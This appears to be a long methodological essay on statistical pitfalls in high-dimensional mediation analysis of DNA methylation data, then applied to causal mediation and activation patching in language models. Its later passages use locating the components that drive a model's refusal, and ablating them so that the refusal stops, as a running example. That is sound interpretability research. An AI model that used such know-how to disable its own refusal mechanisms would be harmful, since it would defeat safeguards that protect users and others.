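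A simplified case shows roughly how large the error can be. Suppose none of 850,000 sites affects the outcome, and a researcher keeps the 290 with the strongest association in 1,000 people. All 290 will have p-values below about 290/850,000, or 0.00034. The researcher then retests them in the same people, with a Bonferroni correction for 290 tests. The cutoff is 0.05/290, or 0.00017, and about 147 of the 290 pass it. The correction should have allowed an average of 0.05 false positives. HIMA's penalised regression would shorten the list further, but it uses the same data and so tends to keep the same chance associations.

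The joint significance test limits false findings because a candidate also needs a small p_α. HIMA screens on β_j alone, which leaves p_α roughly valid. Its false findings therefore come mostly from sites that smoking changes but that don't affect the outcome. If smoking strongly changes 2% of sites, about three of the 147 would pass as mediators. HIMA2 screens on both estimates at once, so screening can distort both p-values.

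Perera and colleagues' simulations show some sign of this problem. With 600 people and uncorrelated candidates, HDMA's FDR was 0.26 when there were 1,000 candidates and 0.37 when there were 5,000. HDMA ran the same number of uncorrected tests both times, because the length of the short list depends only on the number of people, but a larger pool supplies more extreme flukes to fill the list. HIMA and HIMA2 had low error rates in these simulations, but only one candidate in each dataset had a non-zero α_j and a β_j of zero. A real study of smoking would have thousands, so the low rates are limited evidence of how the two methods would perform there.

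Gao and colleagues' results on real data are also fragile. In a study of childhood maltreatment and post-traumatic stress disorder with 128 people, they cut 335,669 sites to 27. With HDMA, they reported two of these, with p-values of 0.020 and 0.046. In a study of alcohol and ovarian cancer, they cut 25,926 sites to 34 and reported four, with p-values from 0.002 to 0.033. None of the six would pass a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 0.05 for its own short list, even without accounting for the screening.

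Fan and Lv propose splitting the sample to avoid this bias. The researcher screens sites using half of the people and estimates the effects in the other half. A site that passed the screen by luck is no more likely than any other site with no effect to look good in the second half. The p-values from the second half are therefore valid for whichever sites passed the screen, and the researcher needs to correct only for the number of those sites.

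The drawback of splitting is the smaller sample. With 500 people in each half, the short list has 161 candidates, and a candidate needs a measured effect of about 3.6 standard errors to pass Bonferroni, compared with 5.4 when all 850,000 are tested. But standard errors in half the sample are 1.41 times as large, so 3.6 of them equal 5.1 of the original standard errors, and the candidate must also pass the screening. For single tests, splitting therefore gains little or nothing over testing everything once, but it does allow a joint model with valid p-values. Collecting new data is much better than splitting. If the researcher screens on all 1,000 people and can then recruit another 1,000, each of the 290 candidates needs a measured effect of about 3.8 standard errors, with no loss of precision.

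### What screening can lose

A mediator that misses the short list is never tested, and no later correction can restore it. The FDR does not account for these misses because it describes only the candidates that the researcher reports.

HIMA and HDMA screen on β_j, so they are most likely to lose mediators with a weak effect on the outcome. For example, a site with an α_j of 0.6 and a β_j of 0.1 has an indirect effect of 0.06, four times that of a site with an α_j of 0.05 and a β_j of 0.3, but screening on β_j ranks the first site lower. HIMA2 screens on the product α_jβ_j, which would rank the two correctly, apart from sampling error.

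Screening on the product doesn't help when effects cancel out, because it still looks at one candidate at a time. Fan and Lv simulated an outcome that depended on four variables:

Y = 5X_1 + 5X_2 + 5X_3 − 10.6X_4 + noise

X_4 has the largest coefficient, but it also has a correlation of 0.71 with each of the other three variables. Through them it appears to raise Y by 3 × 5 × 0.71, or 10.6, which exactly offsets its own effect, so its correlation with Y is zero. With 1,000 candidates and 20, 50 or 70 observations, screening never kept all four variables in 200 simulated datasets. With 100 candidates and 70 observations, it kept all four 74% of the time, but it was keeping about 70 of the 100 candidates, so a random selection of the same size would often have included X_4.

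Fan and Lv proved that screening keeps every true predictor with probability approaching one as the sample grows, under conditions that exclude strong correlation among the candidates and cancellations like that of X_4. The weaker the true effects, the longer the list of kept candidates has to be. This result is more limited than the claim by Gao and colleagues that screening "theoretically guarantees that no true signals are removed".

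Fan and Lv address this by screening repeatedly. After selecting a few variables, the researcher removes their estimated contribution from the outcome, screens the remaining candidates against what is left, and continues until the list is full. Once X_1, X_2 and X_3 are in the model, screening can detect X_4. This version kept all four variables in every simulated dataset. Fan and Lv leave open how far it relaxes the conditions of their proof, and each extra round selects variables again using the same data.

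### How many mediators the methods find

In November 2023, Clark-Boucher and colleagues compared seven methods, five of which can identify individual mediators. They left out HIMA2 because they considered it too similar to HDMA, but *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies* (October 2026) includes it. *Evaluating Methods for High-Dimensional Mediation in Metabolomics Data* (2026) tests HIMA and HDMA on small-molecule data instead of methylation data.

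Clark-Boucher and colleagues simulated datasets with 2,000 candidates, whose correlations came from real methylation data, and either 1,000 or 2,500 people. In the main settings, 20 candidates were mediators, 60 had only a non-zero α_j, 60 had only a non-zero β_j, and 1,860 had neither. This mix is a harder test of false findings than Perera and colleagues' design. For each method and dataset, Clark-Boucher and colleagues chose a cutoff that kept the false discovery proportion below 10%. As in Du and colleagues' comparison of power, the results therefore measure how well each method ranks the candidates, not whether its own cutoff would control errors.

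BSLMM performed best, detecting an average of nine of the 20 mediators (45%) with 2,500 people and the strongest signals. Its detection rate in individual datasets was mostly between 25% and 63%. The average was 1.4 times that of HDMA, the second-best method. Screening may explain some of this lead, because BSLMM analyzed all 2,000 candidates while HDMA and HIMA analyzed only the 320 or so left after screening. When the indirect effect explained 5% of the variation in the outcome instead of 10%, BSLMM's average fell to 25%.

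BSLMM also depends on most effects being close to zero. In another set of simulations, every candidate had at least a small effect. With 1,000 people and the weaker indirect effect, BSLMM came last, and the best method, HIMA, detected only 9% of the mediators with larger effects. So even with an ideal cutoff and only 2,000 candidates, the best method missed more than half of the mediators in favourable conditions and nearly all in poor ones.

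Clark-Boucher and colleagues then applied the methods to the MESA data on education and blood sugar. They first kept the 2,000 of 402,339 sites most strongly associated with education, then cut these to 141 for the four penalised methods (HIMA, HDMA, MedFix and the pathway lasso). They counted a site as found if its estimated contribution was not zero or, for BSLMM, if its probability of a large effect was not zero.

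| Method | Sites available | Sites found |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, FDR of 10% | 2,000 | 0 |
| HIMA | 141 | 3 |
| MedFix | 141 | 3 |
| HDMA | 141 | 11 |
| Pathway lasso | 141 | 141 |
| BSLMM | 2,000 | 3 |

Clark-Boucher and colleagues single out 11 sites that at least two methods found. This agreement means little, because the pathway lasso selected every site it was given, so any site that HIMA, MedFix or HDMA found met the two-method criterion automatically. HIMA and MedFix found the same three sites, and HDMA found them too, which is more informative. Du and colleagues had already identified two of the three by testing sites one at a time, but they used the same cohort, so their result is not independent confirmation.

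The methods found 144 different sites in total. The pathway lasso found 141 of them, so the three that BSLMM found were all outside the second short list, and the penalised methods could not test them. BSLMM was the method that ranked candidates best in the main simulations.

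## What happens when the candidates are correlated?

Methylation levels at neighbouring sites tend to rise and fall together. This correlation can make a site with no effect look like a mediator, and it weakens the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's guarantee on the false discovery rate.

### A mediator and a bystander

A site tested alone can appear to have an effect that comes from a correlated neighbour, as in the earlier example of two sites. This is called signal leakage. Suppose the neighbour is a mediator that affects lung function by β, and the other site is a bystander with no effect of its own. If the two have the same variance and, among people with the same exposure, a correlation of ρ, the bystander appears to have an effect of about ρβ. If smoking also changes the bystander, both of its p-values can be small, and it then passes the joint significance test for a mediator. A stricter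 cutoff does not fix this, because ρβ is not a chance error.

Fitting both sites in one regression removes the leakage but makes the estimates less precise. Each standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), because the regression can use only the variation that the two sites don't share. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 people, a β of 0.2 and outcome noise with a standard deviation of 1.

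| ρ | Bystander alone: effect | Bystander alone: effect in standard errors | Mediator in joint fit: standard error | Mediator in joint fit: effect in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 3.1 | 0.037 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 5.0 | 0.053 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 0.101 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 0.224 | 0.9 |

At a correlation of 0.99, we cannot tell from the joint regression which site matters. If one estimate is too high by 0.3, the other is usually too low by about 0.3, so the sum of the two estimates still has a standard error of only 0.032. The data therefore give clear evidence that at least one of the two sites affects lung function. A lasso will often keep one site and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice.

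### When Benjamini-Hochberg still holds

Correlated candidates also have correlated errors. If chance makes one useless site look good, its neighbours will probably look good too.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (2001) that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR under a condition called positive regression dependency. Roughly, this means that a smaller p-value for a candidate with no effect never makes larger p-values for other candidates more likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed estimates meet this condition if the estimate for each candidate with no effect has zero or positive correlation with every other estimate. Mediation studies normally use two-sided tests, which can violate the condition even when every correlation is positive.

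*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives an example with correlated two-sided tests in which the FDR exceeds 0.0104 at q = 0.01. Statisticians had long believed, mainly from simulations, that the procedure controlled the FDR in this setting. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) shows that the procedure can fail at every q, and that the FDR can reach at least 0.063 at q = 0.05 and 0.121 at q = 0.1. These are lower bounds on the worst case, so larger failures may be possible.

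In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) traced the excess in Dobriban's example to a small share of datasets. In this example, one hidden factor influences every candidate. In 94% of datasets, the factor's value makes the procedure conservative. In the other 6%, the factor pushes the estimates for useless candidates away from zero and pulls those for real effects toward zero, so at its most extreme values nearly all the findings are false. Nobody knows whether a hidden factor ever has these opposite effects in real data.

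Two other results limit how much correlation can raise the FDR when the estimates are normally distributed. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure*, prove a bound that does not grow with the number of tests if correlations weaken with distance, as they tend to along the genome. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves that a low enough q guarantees a low FDR under any correlation, although q may have to be far below the FDR the researcher wants.

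The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure needs no assumption about dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 14.4 for a million candidates, and then runs Benjamini-Hochberg. In the earlier example of 80 detectable features among a million, the cutoff would fall from 8.9 in a million to about 0.56 in a million. A feature would need a measured effect of 5.0 standard errors instead of 4.4, and keeping the same power would take about 22% more prompts. That is a modest increase, but a study that cannot collect more data would miss more features.

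### One study can be far from the average

Even when the FDR is controlled, the false discovery proportion in a single study can be much higher. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) repeatedly shuffled the group labels in real methylation data, so that no site truly differed between the groups. With Benjamini-Hochberg at q = 0.05, more than 95% of the shuffled datasets gave no findings, as the guarantee requires. But the remaining few sometimes gave a very large number of false findings, and the highest number across the simulated and real data was a fifth of all sites. In data on about 65 substances measured in urine, up to 85% appeared to differ. A researcher with a list of 2,000 correlated sites therefore can't assume that any of them are real.

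Sun's analysis explains how a stable average can hide such variation. In any one dataset,

false discovery proportion = q × share of candidates with no effect × inflation

where the inflation is the fraction of useless candidates below the final p-value cutoff, divided by that cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.01 and 3% of the useless candidates fall below it, the inflation is 3. At any fixed cutoff, inflation averages 1 over repeated studies, whatever the correlations. But correlated errors can make the estimates in one study more spread out than theory predicts, and those in the next study less so.

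The average false discovery proportion also tends to correct itself, because a wider spread produces more findings, which loosens the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff, and inflation is smaller at looser cutoffs. For a typical correlation of 0.1 between candidates, Sun calculated that the mean false discovery proportion changes by about 1% of its expected value. Its standard deviation is about 60% of that value, compared with 13% in a simulation of 10,000 independent tests.

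Real correlations can be stronger. Sun took noise from comparisons of randomly chosen liver samples and added artificial effects to 10% of 10,000 genes. Benjamini-Hochberg at q = 0.1 gave an average false discovery proportion of 0.080 over 1,000 such datasets. The proportion averaged 0.015 in the best fifth of the datasets and 0.271 in the worst fifth.

Sun also examined a real leukaemia dataset, in which Benjamini-Hochberg had reported 1,579 of 7,128 genes at q = 0.1. Using cashr, a method that estimates how far correlation has distorted the noise in a given dataset, Sun estimated that 54% of the reported genes were false discoveries, more than five times the 10% target. The true share may be lower, since cashr overestimated the proportion in the liver datasets by 3.6 percentage points on average.

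Kanduri and colleagues suggest that researchers shuffle the labels of their own dataset many times to see how often a list as long as the real one appears by chance. They also recommend Benjamini-Yekutieli as a compromise, which they found made long false lists rarer and shorter but did not eliminate them. Neither suggestion addresses signal leakage, because a bystander's association with the outcome is real.

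### Removing shared variation first

Much of the correlation between distant sites comes from a few shared causes, such as the mix of cell types in a blood sample. *Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing for High-Dimensional Individual Mediation Effects* (Shi, Chen and Wang, 2026) estimates this shared variation and separates it out before testing.

1. Regress each candidate on the exposure. This gives p_α and leaves a residual, the variation that the exposure does not account for.
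2. Find the principal components of the residuals, which are the few patterns that account for most of their joint variation.
3. Subtract these patterns, leaving the part of each residual that is specific to one candidate.
4. Regress the outcome on the exposure, the patterns and the specific parts, using a debiased lasso. The coefficient of each specific part is still β_j, because raising it by one unit raises the candidate by one unit.
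5. Take the larger of p_α and p_β, and control the FDR with a mixture null.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 300 people and 500 candidates. Ten candidates were mediators, and another 240 responded to the exposure but had no effect on the outcome. When every pair of candidates had a correlation of 0.8, the FDR without factor adjustment was 0.20 or 0.64, depending on the debiasing algorithm. With adjustment it was 0.075 or 0.097, both below the target of 0.1. Adjustment also reduced the FDR when the candidates were independent, from about 0.15 to 0.085 or less, so removing correlation can't be the only reason it helps. Power stayed above 91%, but the effects were very strong (roughly 17 standard errors for each β_j with independent candidates).

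The estimate of β_j is now less precise because it relies only on variation specific to candidate j. If shared patterns account for 80% of a site's variation, the standard error is about 2.2 times that of a regression on the site alone. The method also assumes that a few patterns affect most of the candidates, that the remaining correlation is weak, and that very few candidates affect the outcome without responding to the exposure. Two neighbouring sites that nearly duplicate each other for some local reason would still be hard to separate.

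Shi and colleagues applied the method to 811 breast cancer patients, looking for sites through which age affects the activity of MKI67, a gene linked to cell division. They first screened 299,813 sites down to 1,000 using the same patients, and then reported three sites at q = 0.1. Factor adjustment does not correct the bias from that screening. None of the three p-values would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 299,813 sites; the smallest was 8.5 × 10⁻⁷.

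### Testing groups instead of single sites

When two sites have a correlation of 0.99, it is much easier to show that the pair matters than to identify which of the two is responsible. Several methods therefore test a whole gene at once. *Gene set mediation analysis in high-dimensional epigenetic studies* treats methylation along a gene as a smooth curve. Its candidates are a few principal components that together capture about 85% of the variation in the curve between people. The paper argues that genes are the functional units and that findings for single sites replicate poorly. There are also far fewer genes than sites, so the correction for multiple testing is milder.

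The resulting claim is less specific and can be misleading. For example, a gene might have two correlated sites of equal variance. If smoking raises site 1 by 0.5 but doesn't affect site 2, and only site 2 affects the outcome, with an effect of 0.5, then neither site is a mediator. The principal components are the sum and the difference of the two sites, each divided by √2. Smoking raises each component by 0.35. The sum affects the outcome by 0.35 and the difference by −0.35, so their indirect effects are 0.125 and −0.125. A test of the components would find two mediators, even though the total indirect effect is zero.

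*Genome-wide multimediator analyses using the generalized Berk–Jones statistics with the composite test* transforms the sites of each gene in this way. It calls such a case a disjoint effect and deliberately counts it as mediation. Lai and Huang, who wrote the paper, defend this by arguing that effects of exactly zero do not occur in practice. But a non-zero effect can be far too small to matter, and the test could still report the gene. A group-level finding is therefore evidence that the exposure changes something in the gene and that something in the gene affects the outcome, but it does not establish that these are the same thing.

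### When mediators influence one another

Correlation can also arise because one mediator changes another, in which case α_j β_j may not be the causal effect through j even with unlimited data. Suppose that smoking raises site A by 0.5 and directly raises site B by 0.2, and that each unit of A raises B by 0.8. Each unit of A then directly raises the outcome by 0.3, and each unit of B raises it by 0.5. Smoking acts through three paths:

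- through A alone: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- through A and then B: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20
- through B alone: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

Holding A at its non-smoking level would block the first two paths, and holding B at its non-smoking level would block the last two. The table compares these effects with the products from the two kinds of regression, assuming that A and B have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 among people with the same exposure.

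| Quantity | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect removed by holding the site fixed | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| α_j β_j with both sites in the regression | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| α_j β_j with one site at a time | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The joint regression estimates B's effect correctly but misses the part of A's effect that passes through B. Testing one site at a time estimates A's effect correctly but includes leaked signal in the estimate for B. The same data could arise if B influenced A instead, and each regression would then be right for the other site. A researcher who doesn't know the direction of influence therefore can't tell which product to trust. In either case, the sum of the joint products, 0.45, is the total effect through the pair. This is an argument for group-level claims, and Lai and Huang's model doesn't specify the directions of influence within a gene.

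### Four methods compared as correlation rises

In *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies*, Wan-Yu Lin measured how correlation affects HIMA, HDMA, HIMA2 and a fourth method, HDMTS. HDMTS first selects sites one at a time with HDMT. It then drops sites that the others predict too well and runs a stepwise regression on the rest, using a lenient criterion that keeps a site if its p-value is below about 0.16.

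Lin simulated 300 or 600 people and 1,000 or 5,000 candidate sites. The correlation between neighbouring sites was 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and faded with distance, which gave 16 combinations with 1,000 datasets each. The first five sites were mediators. Site 6 affected the outcome but did not respond to the exposure, and site 7 responded to the exposure but did not affect the outcome. Lin also repeated the simulations with weaker effects. Arranging the sites in separate correlated blocks of 100 made little difference to the results.

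| Method | Power | False discovery proportion (target 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| HIMA | Lower than the others | Well below target |
| HDMA | Generally above HIMA | Below target |
| HIMA2 | Generally above HIMA, but falls as correlation rises | Above target only with many candidates per person and no correlation |
| HDMTS | Highest at correlations of 0.25 and 0.5, much lower at 0.75 | Modestly above target, especially at 0.5 |

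Lin attributes the extra false findings of HDMTS to signal leakage. In the simulation, at a correlation of 0.5, site 7 has an apparent β of about 0.20 when tested alone, although its true β is zero. The weakest mediator, site 3, has a true β of 0.15 but an apparent one of 0.58, because its neighbours are also mediators with effects in the same direction. Leakage therefore also helps HDMTS detect true mediators, but only when they lie next to one another and act in the same direction, which may not be true of real data.

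The average false discovery proportion of HDMTS ranged from 0.05 to 0.10 with the β_j halved, and from 0.04 to 0.12 with the β_j cut to a third. Halving the α_j did less harm, since the stepwise regression uses only the outcome. The low proportions of the other three methods are less reassuring than they look. Lin counted the proportion as zero whenever a method reported nothing, which became much more common as the effects weakened. Lin also followed the design of Perera and colleagues' simulations, in which only one site responded to the exposure without affecting the outcome.

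Lin then looked for sites through which body mass index affects fasting blood sugar, using data on about 860,000 sites from 2,366 people in the Taiwan Biobank. HDMT alone selected 73 sites, and the later steps of HDMTS cut these to two.

| Site | HDMA | HIMA | HDMTS | HIMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cg19693031 (gene *TXNIP*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| cg04816311 (*C7orf50*) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
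| cg21291385 (*MRPS6*) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two sites in *CPT1A* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Three other sites | Yes | No | No | No |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The four methods selected eight different sites in total, and all four selected one of them. Earlier studies had linked that site to blood sugar and diabetes, and its HIMA2 p-value, about 7 × 10⁻⁹, would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 860,000 sites. The result holds across different modelling choices, although all four methods used data from the same people.

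The size of the effect is less certain. The estimated indirect effect through the site ranged from 0.067 mg/dL per unit of body mass index with HIMA to 0.130 with HDMTS. HDMTS had only one other site in its final model, so the effects of omitted sites could have raised its estimate. HIMA tended to underestimate effects in the simulations. As Lin points out, nobody knows the true effect, so we can't tell from the data which estimate is closer.

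## Which lessons from genomics hold inside a neural network?

Researchers can't change methylation at one site in 2,366 people and measure the effect on their blood sugar, so the Taiwan Biobank data leave the size of that effect uncertain. In a language model, they can change a single component and measure how the output changes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought causal mediation analysis to language models by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators.

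Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The exposure is the change of word, and the outcome is the ratio. To measure how much of the effect passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man", and recorded the new ratio. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect as changing all of them.

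### Defining a component's effect

For the refusal example, the effect of component j on one pair of prompts is

output on the harmful prompt − output on the harmful prompt with j's activation taken from the harmless prompt

The estimand is the average of this indirect effect over a stated population of prompt pairs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define a component's score in nearly the same way. They stress that the effect on a single pair is a random variable, because it depends on which prompts the researcher draws. Opposite effects can cancel in the average. If a feature raises the chance of refusal on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the other half, its average effect is zero.

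The intervention has to be part of the definition too. Putting the harmless activation into the harmful run is called noising, and putting the harmful activation into the harmless run is called denoising. Researchers often treat the two as interchangeable, but Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they estimate different quantities:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

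The interaction is how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured it on a standard test in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The outcome is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Head L9H9 had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.575, but a noising effect of only 0.294.

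The choice of prompt pairs affects how much this matters. The rankings of heads by noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered prompt only swapped the two names. When it used names with no repetition, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. The interaction is small if the two prompts are similar, and zero if the later layers respond linearly. This probably explains why Vig and colleagues found that attention heads acted almost independently in experiments that changed a single pronoun.

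The table compares the two settings. Most of the comparisons are the author's analysis, not published findings.

| Point | Genomics | Language model | Who draws the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes with and without the exposure | One of the two per person | Both for every prompt | Vig and colleagues |
| Effects that depend on other variables | Known in epidemiology | Common among attention heads | Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
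| Correlated bystander | Can pass as a mediator | Usually exposed by patching | Author's analysis |
| Null hypothesis of exactly zero | Often implausible | Nearly always implausible | Author's analysis |
| Candidates that influence one another | Often assumed away | Built into the network | Author's analysis |
| Values of the mediator | All occur in real people | Some never occur without intervention | Author's analysis |
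| List of candidates | Fixed before the study | Learned by an SAE | Author's analysis |

### What becomes easier

Setting the mediator directly removes most signal leakage. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two activations are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first activation gives a slope of 1, yet changing the first while holding the second fixed has an effect of 0. A single intervention can therefore distinguish the two activations, which no amount of observational data could do.

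SAE features bring back some of the leakage because their directions in activation space overlap. Suppose the directions of a bystander and a mediator have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Removing one unit of the bystander then also removes 0.8 units along the mediator's direction, so the bystander appears to have 80% of the mediator's effect. This comes from the angle between the directions, so it happens even if the two features are never active on the same prompt.

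Patching also avoids the composite null. It changes a component by exactly as much as the change of prompt does, so it measures the indirect effect in one step. Genomic studies estimate α_j and β_j separately because nobody can change a methylation site by exactly as much as smoking does. With patching, the researcher has one number per prompt pair and can test whether the average differs from zero, without HDMT, DACT or other corrections for the mix of nulls.

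A model is also deterministic. The same prompt and the same intervention always give the same probabilities for the next token, so there is no counterpart to laboratory noise, and all the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. (Sampling a full reply does add randomness.)

New prompts are much easier to get than new patients, so researchers can screen on one set of prompts and test on a fresh one, which in genomics would mean recruiting a second cohort. But prompts that share a template provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Vig and colleagues' 2,873 prompts about professions combine 169 professions with 17 templates, so for a claim about sentences in general, the relevant sample size may be closer to 17.

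### Replacing the null of zero

Genomics researchers have already faced the problem that large enough samples make even negligible differences statistically significant. DESeq2 is a program for finding genes whose activity differs between two groups. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, the paper that introduced it, argues that the problem arises because the networks that regulate genes are so interconnected that an effect of exactly zero is implausible for many of them.

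The argument is stronger for a language model, where nearly every component can affect the output through later layers. SAE features are a partial exception, because a feature that is inactive on both prompts of a pair has exactly zero effect on that pair. But its average effect over the population is usually non-zero if it is active on even a few prompts.

Suppose that patching a feature lowers the probability of refusal by an average of 0.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the average is 1.6 standard errors from zero. With 12,000, it is about 5.5, which passes the Bonferroni cutoff for a million features. The effect is real, so this isn't a false discovery in the statistical sense, but it is useless to a developer looking for the features that control refusal.

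The remedy is to test whether the effect is larger than a stated size. *Statistical analysis of differential gene expression relative to a fold change threshold* writes the null hypothesis as an interval, |effect| ≤ τ, where τ is the smallest effect that matters. For an estimate x with standard error s, the p-value given in *Topconfects*, a paper on ranking genes, is

p = [1 − F((|x| − τ)/s)] + [1 − F((|x| + τ)/s)]

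where F is the cumulative distribution of the test statistic. With τ at zero, this is the ordinary two-sided test. If τ is 1 percentage point, the feature above has a p-value of almost exactly 1 at 12,000 prompts, and more prompts will not lower it. A feature with a measured effect of 1.1 points and the same spread has a p-value of about 2 in 100 million, which passes the Bonferroni cutoff.

*edgeR v4*, which describes another program for analyzing gene activity, warns that shortcuts such as testing against zero and then dropping the small estimates can lose control of the FDR. Suppose a feature has a true effect of 0.9 points, just under the threshold of 1 point, and a standard error of 0.2. The effect is easily distinguishable from zero, so the shortcut reports the feature whenever its estimate exceeds 1 point, which happens by chance 31% of the time. The interval test at a cutoff of 0.05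 reports it less than 2% of the time.

Choosing the threshold τ still requires a judgement about what matters. *Topconfects* partly avoids this choice by ranking genes according to the largest threshold each one passes at a chosen FDR. The same ranking would work for features.

Asiaee developed a version of the threshold test for interpretability. It certifies that an average effect exceeds a stated level, and it remains valid if the researcher stops early. Asiaee restored the normal activations of 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, which recovered an average of 97% of the model's preference for the right name. Certifying a recovery above 90% took 102 prompt pairs, and certifying one above 95% took 357, because the test needs more prompts when the threshold is closer to the true effect.

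### Components that feed one another

HIMA2 assumes that methylation sites don't influence one another. The same assumption is false for the components of a language model, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that all later layers take as input.

In the earlier example of smoking and sites A and B, patching would correctly give 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B, whereas each kind of regression got one of them wrong. But these effects add up to 0.65, more than the total effect of 0.45, because both include the path that runs through A and B. A researcher therefore can't add up the effects of the listed components to find what share of a behaviour they explain together.

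Each step in a causal chain can also influence the next without the first affecting the last. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a component may affect an intermediate step but have little effect on the output.

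Mueller looked at a feature in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found the feature but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller used the feature's own activation as the outcome, the search found features for particular numbers, sequences of numbers and increasing sequences. A search for the parts behind a refusal might likewise miss the parts that detect a danger, unless the researcher also runs searches in which the outcomes are the features those parts feed into.

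### Redundant components

Suppose a model refuses if either of two components, A and B, is active, and both are active on harmful prompts. Switching off only one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the refusal. Each therefore has an effect of zero when tested alone, even though switching off both stops the refusal.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that denoising works in this case, because switching on either component in a harmless run is enough to cause a refusal. If refusal needs both components, noising finds both but denoising finds neither. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* therefore recommends using both interventions. The last row of the table shows a case where using both isn't enough. An entry of 1 means the intervention changes whether the model refuses.

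| The model refuses if | Noising one component | Denoising one component | Noising two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is active | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B are both active | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At least two of A, B and C are active | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Using more prompts doesn't help, because the true effect of each component alone is zero. Testing pairs would help, but a million features form about 500 billion pairs. The FDR does not include these misses, just as it does not include mediators lost in screening.

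Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet found the strict redundancy of these examples in a large language model, where the effects of similar components usually add up. Backup components, which take over when others fail, are better documented. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that one backup head's noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after they ablated the main group of heads that copy the right name. Three other heads labelled as backups had about the same effect whether or not the main group was ablated, so a large gap between noising and denoising doesn't by itself identify a backup for a particular group.

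Components can also switch from helping to harming when others are ablated. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit for this task lowered the score difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact but push it toward the wrong one when the circuit is ablated, which could not have been predicted from each head's individual effect.

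### Artificial values and learned candidates

Every methylation level in a genomic study occurred in a real person, but an intervention on a neural network can give a component a value it never otherwise takes. The model's response may then reveal little about its normal behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, warns of this particularly when components are ablated to zero. Average values can be just as artificial. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, a point that no prompt produces.

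*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this concern as a reason to replace a component's value with its value from another prompt instead of zero. The new value is realistic for that component, but its combination with the other components' values may not be, because the rest of the model is still processing the original prompt. Zeroing is less of a problem for SAE features, since each is normally zero on most tokens.

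Features have the disadvantage that the list of candidates is itself an estimate. Unlike a CpG site, which exists whether or not anyone measures it, a feature exists only in the dictionary that a particular training run produced. The main dictionaries that Guo and colleagues used for four models left between 4.5% and 27.5% of the variation in activations unexplained, and a search through features cannot find a mechanism in that remainder. An effect threshold is also meaningful only for a stated dictionary, because a larger dictionary may split one concept into several features. If a concept with an effect of 1.5 percentage points becomes three features with 0.5 each, none of them passes a threshold of 1 point, although the model hasn't changed.

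### Averages of products

Attribution patching estimates the effect on each prompt pair as a product:

effect of j ≈ change in j's activation × gradient of the output with respect to j

The change in activation corresponds to α_j, and the gradient (the change in output per unit of activation) corresponds to β_j. Their product therefore corresponds to α_j β_j for a single prompt pair, apart from the error introduced by treating the model as linear.

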